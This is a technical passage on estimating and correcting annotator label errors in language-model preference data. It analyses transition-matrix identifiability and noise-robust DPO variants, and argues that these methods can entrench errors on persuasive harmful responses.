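One label per pair gives only the first equation, two labels give the first two, and three give as many equations as there are unknowns. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) prove a general version of this in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. When the correct label is uncertain, three independent labels are necessary and sufficient to determine the transition matrix, provided the labels carry some information.

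With two classes the equations have a simple solution. Writing u for 1 − a and v for b,

u + v = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²)

uv = (m₁m₃ − m₂²) / (m₂ − m₁²)

With flip rates of 60% and 5% and each response correct half the time, m₁ is 22.5%, m₂ is about 8.1% and m₃ is about 3.2%. Then u and v add up to 0.45 and multiply to 0.02, so they must be 0.40 and 0.05.

The equations do not determine which number is u. Setting u to 0.40 gives the true flip rates, 60% and 5%, while setting it to 0.05 gives 95% and 40%. Assuming a + b is less than one selects the correct pair of rates here. Repeated labels can therefore reveal a flip rate above one half, provided errors in the other direction are rare and the sample contains enough pairs of both kinds.

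Assuming that annotators are right more often than not selects the wrong answer when they are worse than chance overall. Suppose the safe response is correct and 60% of raters miss this. Out of 1,000 such pairs with three raters each, about 64 will get three votes for the safe response, 288 will get two, 432 will get one and 216 will get none. If the harmful response were correct and raters erred 40% of the time, the expected counts would be the same. Adding more raters would not separate the two cases. Liu and colleagues count finding either solution as success, noting that a noise rate of 80% corresponds to one of 20%, and suggest assuming a rate below 50% to choose between them. That is reasonable for photographs of cats, but not for persuasive harmful responses, which may mislead most raters.

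The theorem also assumes the pattern of votes is known. Three votes on one pair give very little information about that pattern, so a developer has to pool many pairs and assume they share the same flip rates. If some messages fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, the votes on each pair are no longer independent given the correct answer, and the equations give misleading results.

Labeling every item in a large dataset several times is expensive. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate that ten annotations for each of about two million online comments, in seven categories, cost roughly two million dollars. Repeatedly labeling a random sample from each stratum would cost far less and is enough to estimate flip rates.

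### Labels borrowed from similar pairs

Most datasets have one label per pair, so Zhu and colleagues borrow the others from similar texts. Their tool, Docta, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then counts how often the labels on neighbouring texts agree, and solves equations like those above for the flip rates. To find individual errors, it ranks labels by how well their neighbours support them and flags the least supported. The estimated matrix determines how many to flag, because by Bayes' rule the share of recorded labels of class j that are correct is

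(probability that class j receives label j) × (share of examples in class j) / (share of labels that are j)

The method assumes that neighbouring texts have the same correct label and the same flip rates. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that over 99% of examples share a correct label with their two nearest neighbours when the embedding comes from a model trained on clean labels, but only about 80% do with weaker embeddings. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of labels wrong, where the errors depended on the image. The estimated matrix entries were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points with an embedding from a model trained on slightly noisy labels, and by 2.5 points with the best embedding, which came from a model trained without labels.

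Preference pairs are harder to match than photographs. The two conversations in a pair often differ only in the last reply, so joining them in either order produces almost the same text, even though the order determines the correct label. Two close neighbours can then have opposite correct labels just because their responses are in a different order. Defining the classes by content avoids this problem.

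Even perfect matching does not help when similar pairs share the same error. Suppose that each of the 10,000 pairs has one response from a safety-trained model and one from an unfiltered model, and that the labels record which model won. The safety-trained model's response is always the correct choice, but the method does not know this. Neighbours' labels favour it 95% of the time in plain pairs and 40% of the time in persuasive ones. Solving the equations gives exactly these two numbers and the following interpretation:

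| | Truth | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairs (90%) | Safety-trained response better, 5% errors | Safety-trained response better, 5% errors |
| Persuasive pairs (10%) | Safety-trained response better, 60% errors | Unfiltered response better, 40% errors |
| Overall error rate | 10.5% | 8.5% |

The inferred flip rates add up to 45%, so they pass the usual check, and they fit the data perfectly. Among the persuasive pairs, Docta's ranking and the search by Song and colleagues would both tend to flag the correct labels as errors.

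Zhu and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts into local datasets, within which a single matrix of flip rates may hold. This is worth doing when flip rates vary. If two groups have true rates of 5% and 60%, any single rate applied to both must be off by at least 55 percentage points in total. But the labels in a local dataset of persuasive harms are still split 60 to 40, which fits either a 60% flip rate or a 40% flip rate with the correct labels reversed.

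Evidence that does not share the annotators' weakness would be more useful. Liu and colleagues prove that one label per example is enough within a group with a single transition matrix if there are at least as many informative features as classes and the features are independent of one another given the correct label. Preference pairs would need two such features. An automatic check of drug doses might be one, but a measure of confident tone would be a poor choice because tone also influences the annotators.

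### Annotators' track records

Another approach estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this while training the language model, using expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting a model to those estimates. Let η be an annotator's reliability, the probability that one of their labels is correct, and let s be the probability, according to the current language model, that the recorded winner really is better. The probability that the label is correct is then

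w = sη / [sη + (1 − s)(1 − η)]

For an annotator with a reliability of 90%, w is 90% when the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning. If the model gives the recorded winner a 5% chance, w falls to 32%. Training then uses the recorded label with weight w and the reversed label with weight 1 − w, so in this case the reversed label has more weight. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

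Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true reliability if each update uses the full dataset and the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match those of correct labels. The calibration condition limits the result's practical use, because a developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025), tests the result by adding artificial errors to a dataset and treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimates closely followed the true reliability with both one and two simulated annotators.

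The main experiments used datasets that did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels as one person's. RE-PO raised win rates by up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of response quality. The reweighting clearly helps, but the gain does not show that the estimated reliability is right. The starting value for that estimate also affected the results, although in the idealised theory it should not. In one comparison, starting at 90% gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, while starting at 55%, 75% or 99% gave about 31%.

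A single reliability per annotator cannot represent someone who is excellent on plain harms and poor on persuasive ones. Suppose one person labelled all 10,000 pairs with a true overall reliability of 89.5%, and the model can distinguish the two kinds of pair. Any reliability from 95% to 100% then fits the recorded labels perfectly. At 95%, the model estimates that the safe response is always better in plain pairs and that the harmful one is better in 61% of persuasive pairs. The true 89.5% fits worse, because an annotator with that reliability on every pair could not produce plain pairs on which 95% of labels agree. Hölder-DPO, a training objective that also estimates the share of wrong labels, likewise gives one figure for the whole dataset.

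A developer could fit a separate reliability for each annotator and stratum. On persuasive harms, however, the model would again fit the data equally well with annotators mostly right or mostly wrong, and starting from a reliability of 90% would steer the procedure towards the solution in which they beat chance. If three out of five annotators fall for a persuasive answer, the two who see through it may be given the low reliability estimates.

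In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues also estimate reliability and infer the correct labels from several annotators. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization, then prioritizes pairs on which annotators agree. This should help with near-ties, where split votes carry little information. It would do harm when a persuasive answer fools almost everyone, because agreement on the wrong label would give that pair more influence.

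### Why estimates for Anthropic's data differ

Published figures for suspected label errors in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH) range from about 5% to 39%:

| Source | Unit | Suspected errors | What contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pair | 5.4% | Labels on similar pairs |
| Song and colleagues | Pair, chosen at random | 14.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Zhu and colleagues | Single conversation | 15.1% | Labels on similar conversations |
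| *RLTHF* | Pair | 25% | A reward model trained on the labels |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Probably single response | 39.0% | A model's predictions, using the tool Cleanlab |

Much of the variation comes from splitting pairs. The 39% figure covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Song and colleagues searched, so each response was probably a separate sample. Splitting a pair labels the better response "good" and the worse one "bad". When both responses are harmless, one gets a false "bad" label even though the annotator made no mistake.

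If every chosen response in Anthropic's data were labelled "safe" and every rejected one "unsafe", about 47% of the labels would be wrong according to the GPT-4o-mini verdicts that Kumar and colleagues collected. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs in the harmlessness part of the data into separately labelled responses. They estimated flip rates of about 50% in both directions, so the labels carried no information, which they attribute mainly to the splitting. One conversation that Docta relabelled as harmful contains advice on drugging someone at a bar. It may have been labelled "harmless" originally only because the alternative was worse.

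Other datasets show the same pattern. Cleanlab flagged 47.8% of samples in SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the researchers used ratings of individual responses. Careless voting may explain some of the flags in SHP, but a tool designed for absolute labels will report false errors in almost any set of comparisons.

A tool can flag a smaller share of labels than it estimates are flipped. For BeaverTails, Docta estimated flip rates of 15.4% and 11.1% but changed only 7.0% of the labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative. The 5.4% for whole pairs may therefore be lower than the flip rate the method itself would estimate, and it would also miss errors that neighbouring pairs share.

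The remaining differences depend on what counts as the reference label. Neither a reward model nor Gemini is a reliable reference, so the 25% and 14.9% estimates are probably both too high. The studies also cover different material. Zhu and colleagues used only the harmlessness comparisons, while Song and colleagues also included those about helpfulness. For whole pairs, a true error rate between 5% and 15% seems more plausible than 39%, but none of these figures gives the error rate for persuasive harms.

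### A trusted sample of 100 pairs

A developer who needs that rate can draw 100 pairs at random from the persuasive stratum and have experts relabel them blind. Suppose the experts favour the safe response every time and 60 of the recorded labels disagree. The estimated flip rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 50.2% to 69.1%, which is barely enough to show that most of the stratum's labels are wrong. If the true rate is 60%, only about 54% of samples of this size will give an interval entirely above 50%.

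Experts also make mistakes, so the observed disagreement d can overstate or understate the flip rate. If planted pairs show that experts err 5% of the time, independently of the annotators, the discrepancy is small, and the corrected flip rate is (d − 0.05)/0.90. This gives 61%, with an interval from about 50% to 71%. The correction does not work if experts and annotators are misled by the same answers.

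This sample fills only one row of the content-based matrix, because the persuasive response was never correct. Suppose another stratum yields 100 pairs. The plainer response is correct in 80 of them, and 48 of those are labeled wrongly. The persuasive response is correct in the other 20, and one of those is labeled wrongly. The estimated flip rates are again 60% and 5%, but the intervals are 49% to 70% for the first kind of pair and 1% to 24% for the second. The rarer kind needs extra sampling if its flip rate matters.

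Trusted labels are especially valuable when combined with repeated ones. Suppose three independent raters have labelled each persuasive pair, and their votes fit a flip rate of 60% or 40% equally well. More ordinary labels would not show which rate is right, but a few trusted labels can. If the rate is 60%, a unanimous vote is wrong 77% of the time, and if it is 40%, only 23% of the time. Checking nine unanimous pairs against trusted labels and seeing whether most of the votes were wrong would identify the right rate about 97% of the time.

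The size of the flip rate remains uncertain, which affects any method that uses it to correct the labels. Recovering p means dividing the recorded distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. A flip rate of 60% reverses the recorded preference and multiplies its distance from an even split by 5. The multiplier is 2.6 at the upper end of the original interval and about 250 at the lower end, where it would produce impossible probabilities. The direction of the correct preference is much better established. All 100 expert labels favour the safe response, so the interval for how often experts favour it on such pairs starts at 96%.

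## Training objectives that assume one error rate

Several variants of DPO are meant to compensate for wrong labels. Some take an assumed error rate as a setting, so a developer whose audit finds 10.5% of the labels wrong could enter that number. Others need no assumed rate and instead give less weight to labels that contradict the model. With their usual settings, these variants change how strongly the model follows the majority of the labels on a given kind of pair, but not which response it ends up preferring.

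To compare the objectives, let v = σ(g) be the probability that the model currently gives to a recorded label, where g is the score gap in favour of the recorded winner. Ordinary DPO has the loss −log v and weights each pair's gradient by 1 − v. An objective's target for a group of similar pairs is the probability of preferring the safe response at which the group's gradients cancel. For DPO, the target is q, the share of labels that favour the safe response.

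### Smoothing and debiasing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed the simplest variant in 2023. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, takes an assumed flip rate c and trains on a blend of each label and its reverse:

cDPO loss = −(1 − c) log v − c log(1 − v)

The weight on a pair is 1 − v − c. It reaches zero when v is 1 − c and turns negative above that, which stops the model from becoming too sure of any label. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that this loss is an upper bound on the one that the flip formula implies, −log[(1 − c)v + c(1 − v)]. But cDPO does not undo label errors, because its target is

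½ + (1 − 2c)(q − ½)

Uniform errors at a rate e have already multiplied the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, and cDPO shrinks it again.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed their own variant, rDPO, in 2024. It subtracts the reversed label where cDPO adds it, and then rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − c) log v + c log(1 − v)] / (1 − 2c)

Write A for the DPO loss on a pair's correct label and B for the loss on the reverse of that label. If the true flip rate is e, the average rDPO loss on the pair is

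[(1 − e − c)A + (e − c)B] / (1 − 2c)

When c equals e, only A remains, so the average loss is exactly what correct labels would give. The weight on a pair is 1 − v + c/(1 − 2c), so rDPO pushes harder than DPO towards every recorded label, right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this helps on average because fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

They also prove a bound on how far a simple model's learned parameters can be from the best ones. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2c), where c is the flip rate, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2c)² times as many pairs as with correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10.5% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes a single flip rate that the developer knows.

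To test rDPO, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a task of writing positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. rDPO also did best when they trained on Anthropic's HH data without adding errors. For that test, they set c to 10% after comparing four values by accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels came from the same annotators, so this comparison cannot reveal errors that the annotators make consistently.

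*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches rDPO with one noise rate for the whole dataset and gives 5% to 20% as the range for most real annotation noise.

### An average that fits no pair

In the 10,000-pair example, 10.5% is the correct average, but the flip rate is 5% on plain harms and 60% on persuasive ones. Putting e = 60% and c = 10.5% into the formula for the average loss gives 0.37A + 0.63B, so on persuasive harms rDPO trains mainly on the wrong answer. Its target for the safe response is

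(q − c) / (1 − 2c) = (0.40 − 0.105) / 0.79 = 37%

rDPO's target is further from the truth than the 40% that ordinary DPO learns. cDPO's target is 0.105 + 0.79 × 0.40, or 42%, which is slightly closer but still below the 50% needed to favor the safe response. With β = 0.1, the model's odds of producing the harmful response rather than the safe one would grow by a factor of about 58 under DPO, 177 under rDPO and 24 under cDPO before the opposing training updates balanced.

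On plain harms, cDPO's target is 86%, which makes the model less sure than it should be. rDPO's target is 0.845/0.79, or about 107%, which is not a valid probability. Its average loss on these harms is 1.07A − 0.07B. As the score gap widens, A shrinks towards zero while B grows without limit, so the loss keeps falling and has no finite minimum. With a target of 100%, the loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, but it levels off and the push towards a wider gap fades. With rDPO, a net push of about 0.07 remains however wide the gap becomes. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops, and the proof by Chowdhury and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that scores are bounded.

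rDPO's targets average exactly 100% over all 10,000 pairs. This average is correct, since the safe response is always the right one, but only because targets that are too high on one kind of pair offset targets that are too low on the other. Choosing a different c would not correct the targets for the persuasive pairs. rDPO divides the difference between q and 50% by 1 − 2c, and cDPO multiplies it by the same number. That number is positive for any c below one half, so both methods keep a recorded preference of 40% below 50%.

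### Giving less weight to implausible labels

Two other methods from 2024 don't need an assumed error rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which borrows from distributionally robust optimization, a way of training a model to cope with data that differ somewhat from the sample at hand. Its loss is

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log(average of v^(1/β′))

where β′ is a positive setting and the average runs over the training pairs. The weight on a pair is 1 − v, as in DPO, multiplied by v^(1/β′) and divided by the average of that quantity. A label that the model finds implausible therefore counts for less. As β′ grows, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

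DPO has been tested at different levels of "pairwise noise," a term for wrong rankings as distinct from poor responses. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the theory behind Dr. DPO bounds a worst-case risk but does not identify which comparisons are flipped, and neither does the theory behind the other robust objectives.

In the 10,000-pair example, Dr. DPO makes the model more certain of whichever response most labels favour. If β′ is above 1, it multiplies the score gap that DPO would learn by β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ = 2, the gap on persuasive harms doubles from −0.41 to −0.81. At β′ = 1, the gap has no finite optimum, and the target for the safe response on these pairs is 0%.

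Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combined a new loss with a filter. The loss adds a second term to DPO's:

ROPO loss = [4α / (1 + α)²] · [−log v + α(1 − v)]

The weight on a pair is [4α/(1 + α)²] · (1 − v)(1 + αv). With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight peaks at 1 when the model is almost undecided and falls to about a quarter as v approaches zero, so labels that the model strongly contradicts lose most, but not all, of their influence. Training alternates with a filtering step that drops the 20% of pairs with the highest losses.

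Liang and colleagues prove that this alternation converges. They also prove that the second term of the loss, used alone, has the same minimum with and without label errors if the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half. Their experiments meet that condition because they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random, in two dialogue datasets and one summarization dataset. On the summarization dataset with 40% of labels flipped, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ROPO beat the reference summaries 75.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for DPO.

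ROPO's loss seems to contribute more than its filtering, although the researchers call filtering the most effective part of the method. On one dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering added less than two points. The loss also makes the filter more accurate. In one comparison, about 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses.

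With α = 14, the loss alone has a target of 99.6% on plain harms and 11.5% on persuasive ones. Suppose the filter then removes the 2,000 pairs with the highest losses, which are all 1,000 persuasive pairs (400 labeled correctly and 600 incorrectly) and 1,000 plain pairs (550 labeled correctly and 450 incorrectly). The remaining labels are all correct, but none are for persuasive pairs. This could be an improvement, because the model might carry its preference for safe responses over from plain harms to persuasive ones.

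ROPO's last step makes that less likely. To avoid losing important prompts, it generates new responses to each discarded prompt and pairs them with the original responses, always labelling the original as preferred. It then keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. If the model has already learned to favour the persuasive harmful response, the pair it keeps will tend to be one in which that response is labelled as preferred.

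### Losses that uniform noise cannot shift

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, which replaces the DPO term with a symmetric loss. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − v, for which K is 1 and the weight on a pair is v(1 − v). Another is the ramp loss, which falls linearly between g = −1 and g = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so pairs with wider gaps have no weight.

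Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proved in 2015 that such losses withstand uniform errors in classification, and the reason takes one line of algebra. If A is the loss on the correct label, the loss on the reverse is K − A, so the average loss at a flip rate of e is

(1 − e)A + e(K − A) = (1 − 2e)A + eK

Let A be the loss on the correct label and K a constant. A uniform error rate below one half shrinks the A term and adds a constant to the average loss, so the minimum does not move. At a flip rate of 60%, however, the average is −0.2A + 0.6K, and minimising it makes A as large as possible. With the sigmoid loss, the target probability of preferring the safe response on persuasive harms is then 0%.

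Nishimori and colleagues show that, with unlimited training data, minimizing SymPO's symmetric loss ranks responses in the correct order, and that a language model with correctly ordered scores earns a higher average reward than the model it started from. The method does not recover the size of the differences between responses.

The researchers randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels in HH and a second preference dataset. With 40% flipped in HH, the sigmoid loss gave a win rate of 82.1%, compared with 79.6% for DPO and 81.2% for ROPO's loss without its filter. rDPO reached only 79.7% even though it received the true error rate, so its large advantage on film reviews does not seem to extend to HH. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on helpfulness, so these win rates are weak evidence about safety.

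Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that are more common in one direction, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. They argue that swapping the two responses flips the label, so unequal error rates amount to uniform noise at the average rate. As with transition matrices, this holds for errors that depend on a response's position but not for those that depend on its text. In the earlier example of the flat warning and the warm, persuasive message, the average error rate of 32.5% is well below one half, yet a model that can detect persuasive prose will still learn to prefer it on every such pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors are independent of content, and they leave content-dependent errors to future work.

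### Influence functions and Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO, the most ambitious of these methods, aims to train as if the wrong labels were not there, and then to identify them. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) argue for it in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* using influence functions, a tool from robust statistics.

An influence function measures how strongly a small amount of contamination moves a trained model. Let θ* be the parameters learned from correct labels, and θ*(ε) the parameters learned when a small share ε of the training pairs is flipped. The influence function is the derivative of θ*(ε) at ε = 0. It equals the average gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs, scaled by the curvature of the loss on the correct ones. Only the gradient depends on the flipped pairs, so the key quantity is the weight an objective gives to a flipped label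 when the model is otherwise correct.

An objective is redescending if a flipped label's influence falls to zero as v, the correct model's probability for that label, falls to zero and the label becomes more blatantly wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues test earlier objectives by taking the limit of each weight. DPO's weight, 1 − v, rises to 1. cDPO's weight rises to 1 − c and rDPO's to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), which are 0.90 and 1.13 for c = 10.5%. For IPO, a variant with a squared loss, the influence grows without limit. None of the four is redescending, and all of them give the most obviously wrong labels the most influence.

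The paper reaches the same conclusion about Dr. DPO, but that part of the proof looks mistaken. Dr. DPO divides v^(1/β′) by its average over the training data. As ε goes to zero, v^(1/β′) vanishes, but the average stays well above zero because almost all of those data are correct pairs, so the label loses its influence. The proof instead takes the average over the flipped pairs alone, which makes the numerator and denominator shrink together, so the weight appears to approach 1. By the paper's own definition, Dr. DPO and SymPO's sigmoid loss both seem to be redescending.

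Hölder-DPO starts from the fact that ordinary DPO minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is very sensitive to outliers. It substitutes a less sensitive measure, and the result is

Hölder-DPO loss = −(1 + γ) · (average of v^γ) + γ · (average of v^(1+γ))

where γ is a positive setting, 2 by default. The theory calls for the second average to run over all possible pairs, but the code uses the training pairs, which the researchers acknowledge is a coarse approximation. The weight on a pair in the code is

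γ(1 + γ) · v^γ · (1 − v)²

The factor v^γ makes the objective redescending, because it goes to zero as v does. At γ = 2 the weight is 6v²(1 − v)², which peaks at v = 1/2, where the model is undecided. A label the model gives a 5% probability has about 1/28 of that peak weight. In DPO, the same label would have almost twice the weight of one on which the model is undecided.

With its default setting of γ = 2, Hölder-DPO is also a symmetric loss. The loss on a label is −3v² + 2v³, and the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to −1. The algebra for SymPO therefore applies unchanged, including the result for a flip rate of 60%.

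Once the model is trained, Hölder-DPO estimates the share of correct labels as

(average of v) × (average of v^γ) / (average of v^(1+γ))

If the model gave every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this value would equal the share of correct labels. The method subtracts it from 1 to estimate the error rate, then flags that share of the labels, starting with those that have the lowest v.

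All the controlled tests flipped labels at random, up to 40% of them. On the film-review task, Hölder-DPO achieved the highest rewards at every error rate. Its estimates of the error rate were accurate up to a true rate of 20% but then levelled off, reaching only 24% when 40% of labels were flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought that estimate to 41%, but more correct labels were then wrongly flagged as flipped. On a cleaned version of HH with added flips, the researchers describe both the estimates and the detection of flipped labels as nearly perfect.

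### The 25% estimate for Anthropic's data

Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to the original HH labels and estimated that about 25% were wrong, the highest figure for the three datasets they examined. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rates of every objective they tried. Ordinary DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the unfiltered data.

The figure matches the share of labels that the reward model in *RLTHF* contradicted, but this is weaker support than it seems, because both numbers count labels that contradict a model trained on the same data. When careful annotators split 70 to 30 on a close call, a symmetric loss pushes the model towards certainty, and the minority's labels then look like errors even though those annotators made no mistake. The estimate also depends on how confident the model has become. For a model that contradicts a quarter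 of the labels, the formula yields an error rate of 24% if the model gives 95% probability to the labels it agrees with and 5% to the rest, but only 4% if it gives them 60% and 40%.

Fujisawa and colleagues also inspected the removed pairs. In many of them, the user made a request that a model should refuse, and both responses complied. In the two examples they print, one user asks how to take cocaine at a party and another asks where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. The annotator rejected the more informative response in both. The researchers consider these labels flipped, because the more informative response is the more helpful one.

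The annotators were right under a safety policy. When a user asks for help spying on someone, the response that gives less help is the less harmful one, and crowdworkers on Anthropic's harmlessness task were supposed to judge which response was less harmful. The method therefore removed a correct safety label in both printed examples. Two examples can't show how common this is, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the method.

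Win rates could have improved even if the method removed useful safety labels. The judge, a small model from the GPT-4 family, picked the better response overall, so a model could gain more from better labels on ordinary questions than it lost from missing safety labels. Anyone using the method to clean safety data should read a sample of the removed pairs from each stratum before deleting them.

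### What a correct model would make of a flipped label

Unlike the proofs for rDPO and SymPO, the theory of Hölder-DPO does not require every pair to have the same flip rate. The flipped pairs can come from any part of the data, as long as they make up less than half of it. In principle, this covers the 10,000-pair example. However, the theory also assumes that a correct model gives flipped labels a negligible probability, so that the average of v^γ over them is close to zero.

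This assumption is reasonable for open threats but doubtful for anything subtle, because close calls violate it. If correct labels favour one response 60% of the time, a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 40%. With γ = 2, v^γ is 0.16 for the flipped label and 0.36 for the correct one, so the flipped label still has considerable influence. Its v^γ falls to 0.04 if correct labels favour one response 80% of the time, and to 0.0025 at 95%.

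Experts have no doubt about a persuasive harm, and an ideal model would be equally certain, but a real model may not be, even when trained on perfect labels. If it cannot detect that a dose in a medical answer is dangerous, it will only weakly prefer the safe answer and will give the reversed label nearly the same probability as the correct one.

The assumption describes models close to the correct one. The theory shows that training would change such a model little, but it does not show that training will produce one. On the persuasive pairs, with γ = 2, a model certain of the safe response has an average loss of −0.4, while one certain of the harmful response has a lower average loss of −0.6 because its answer fits the labels better. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the harmful response on these pairs.

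Fujisawa and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in an appendix. They state that their notion of robustness treats the majority opinion in the data as the truth and deviating minorities as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as removing toxic language, where most people share the same standard, but the assumption fails when most annotators make the same mistake.

A developer with a trusted sample can check the assumption after training by reversing the expert labels on 100 persuasive pairs and averaging v^γ over the reversed labels. A value near zero means that the model assigns low probability to the reversed labels, as the theory requires. In the 10,000-pair example, the value would be near 1.

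### How the correct minority disappears

The table compares the objectives on the 10,000-pair example. The second column gives the weight of a label that the model assigns a probability of 5%, relative to the weight of a label that it assigns 50%. The other columns show the target probability of preferring the safe response, which is always correct.

| Objective | Relative weight of a contradicted label | Target on plain harms | Target on persuasive harms |
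|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 95% | 40% |
| cDPO (c = 10.5%) | 2.1 | 86% | 42% |
| rDPO (c = 10.5%) | 1.7 | 107% (no finite minimum) | 37% |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | 0.19 | 100% | 0% |
| ROPO, loss only (α = 14) | 0.40 | 99.6% | 11.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 0.19 | 100% | 0% |
| Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |

Some objectives reduce the weight of labels that contradict what the model has learned from similar pairs. They do best on plain harms, where those labels are the errors, and worst on persuasive harms, where they are the 40% of labels that annotators got right.

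Using Hölder-DPO as a filter makes this permanent. A fully trained model contradicts 450 wrong labels on plain harms and 400 correct labels on persuasive harms, so the method estimates an error rate of 8.5% and flags those 850 pairs. Removing them lowers the dataset's true error rate from 10.5% to 6.6%, but all 600 remaining persuasive pairs are labelled wrongly. Ordinary DPO trained on the filtered labels learns a 0% preference for the safe response on persuasive harms, compared with the 40% it would have learned from the original labels.

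A capable language model already has some idea of what is dangerous from its earlier training, but the objectives don't use that knowledge to weigh labels. DPO scores a response only by how much its probability has changed during training, so every gap starts at zero and every v at one half. Hölder-DPO gives labels the most weight when v is one half, and the first updates on the persuasive pairs follow the majority.

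The plain pairs could still protect the model. Suppose it first learns from the plain pairs to prefer safe responses in general, and reaches a 90% preference for the safe response on the persuasive pairs before it learns to treat those pairs differently. DPO would then lower that preference with a net push of 0.5. Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 would push in the same direction about 50 times more weakly, so a short training run might end before much damage was done.

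At higher values of γ, the push can reverse. With γ = 4, a model whose preference for the safe response has risen above about 55% will move towards the correct answer, although 60% of the labels oppose it. Likewise, if 60% of the labels on some kind of pair are correct but the rest of the data have pushed the model's preference for the right answer below about 45%, it will move towards the wrong one. The outcome at this setting depends on the order in which the model learns, and random flips spread evenly over the data do not test that dependence.

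## Training objectives that let the error rate vary with content

When only 40% of the recorded labels favor the safe response, a training objective can still recover a preference for it by using the right flip rates, 60% for persuasive harms and 5% for plain ones, but not by assuming one error rate for every pair. Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 aim for something like this. The main difficulty is identifying which pairs have the high rate, and the methods differ mainly in the evidence they use.

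### A flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues presented flipping-aware direct preference optimization, or FA-DPO, at the AAAI conference in 2026. It gives every pair its own flip rate e. As before, let v be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. By the flip formula, an annotator would record this label with probability (1 − e)v + e(1 − v), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that:

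FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − e)v + e(1 − v)]

Setting e to zero gives ordinary DPO. In general, the weight on a pair is DPO's weight, 1 − v, multiplied by a factor that depends on the flip rate:

(1 − v) · (1 − 2e)v / [(1 − 2e)v + e]

When the model is undecided (v = 0.5), the weight is (1 − 2e)/2. This gives 0.5 at a flip rate of zero, as in DPO, and 0.45 at 5%. At 50% the weight is zero because the label carries no information. At 60% it is −0.1, so training pushes the model towards the response the annotator rejected. The push is weak because a label with a 60% chance of being wrong is only weak evidence for the opposite answer. cDPO's weight can also turn negative, but only when the model is already very sure of a label, whereas FA-DPO's is negative whenever e is above one half, however sure the model is.

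Labels to which the model assigns a very low probability also have less influence than in DPO. At a flip rate of 5%, a label with a probability of 1% under the model has a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.99 in DPO.

For a group of similar pairs in which a share q of the labels favours the safe response, FA-DPO's target is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

or the nearer of 0% and 100% if the result falls outside that range. This is rDPO's target with the group's own flip rate in place of the average. In the 10,000-pair example, the true rates give (0.95 − 0.05)/0.90 on plain harms and (0.40 − 0.60)/(−0.20) on persuasive ones. Both equal 100%, which is correct.

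A developer could use audited flip rates directly in this loss. The rate for persuasive harms need not be exact, but it has to be on the correct side of 50%. When 40% of the labels favour the safe response, any rate between 50% and 60% gives a target of 100%. A rate of 69%, the upper end of the interval from the trusted sample of 100 pairs, still gives 76%. But any rate between 40% and 50% gives a target of 0%. If the audit's interval includes rates on both sides of 50%, the developer therefore has to choose between opposite targets.

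### Estimating the flip rate from length, perplexity and margin

Xu and colleagues do not use an audit. They estimate each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression:

e = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

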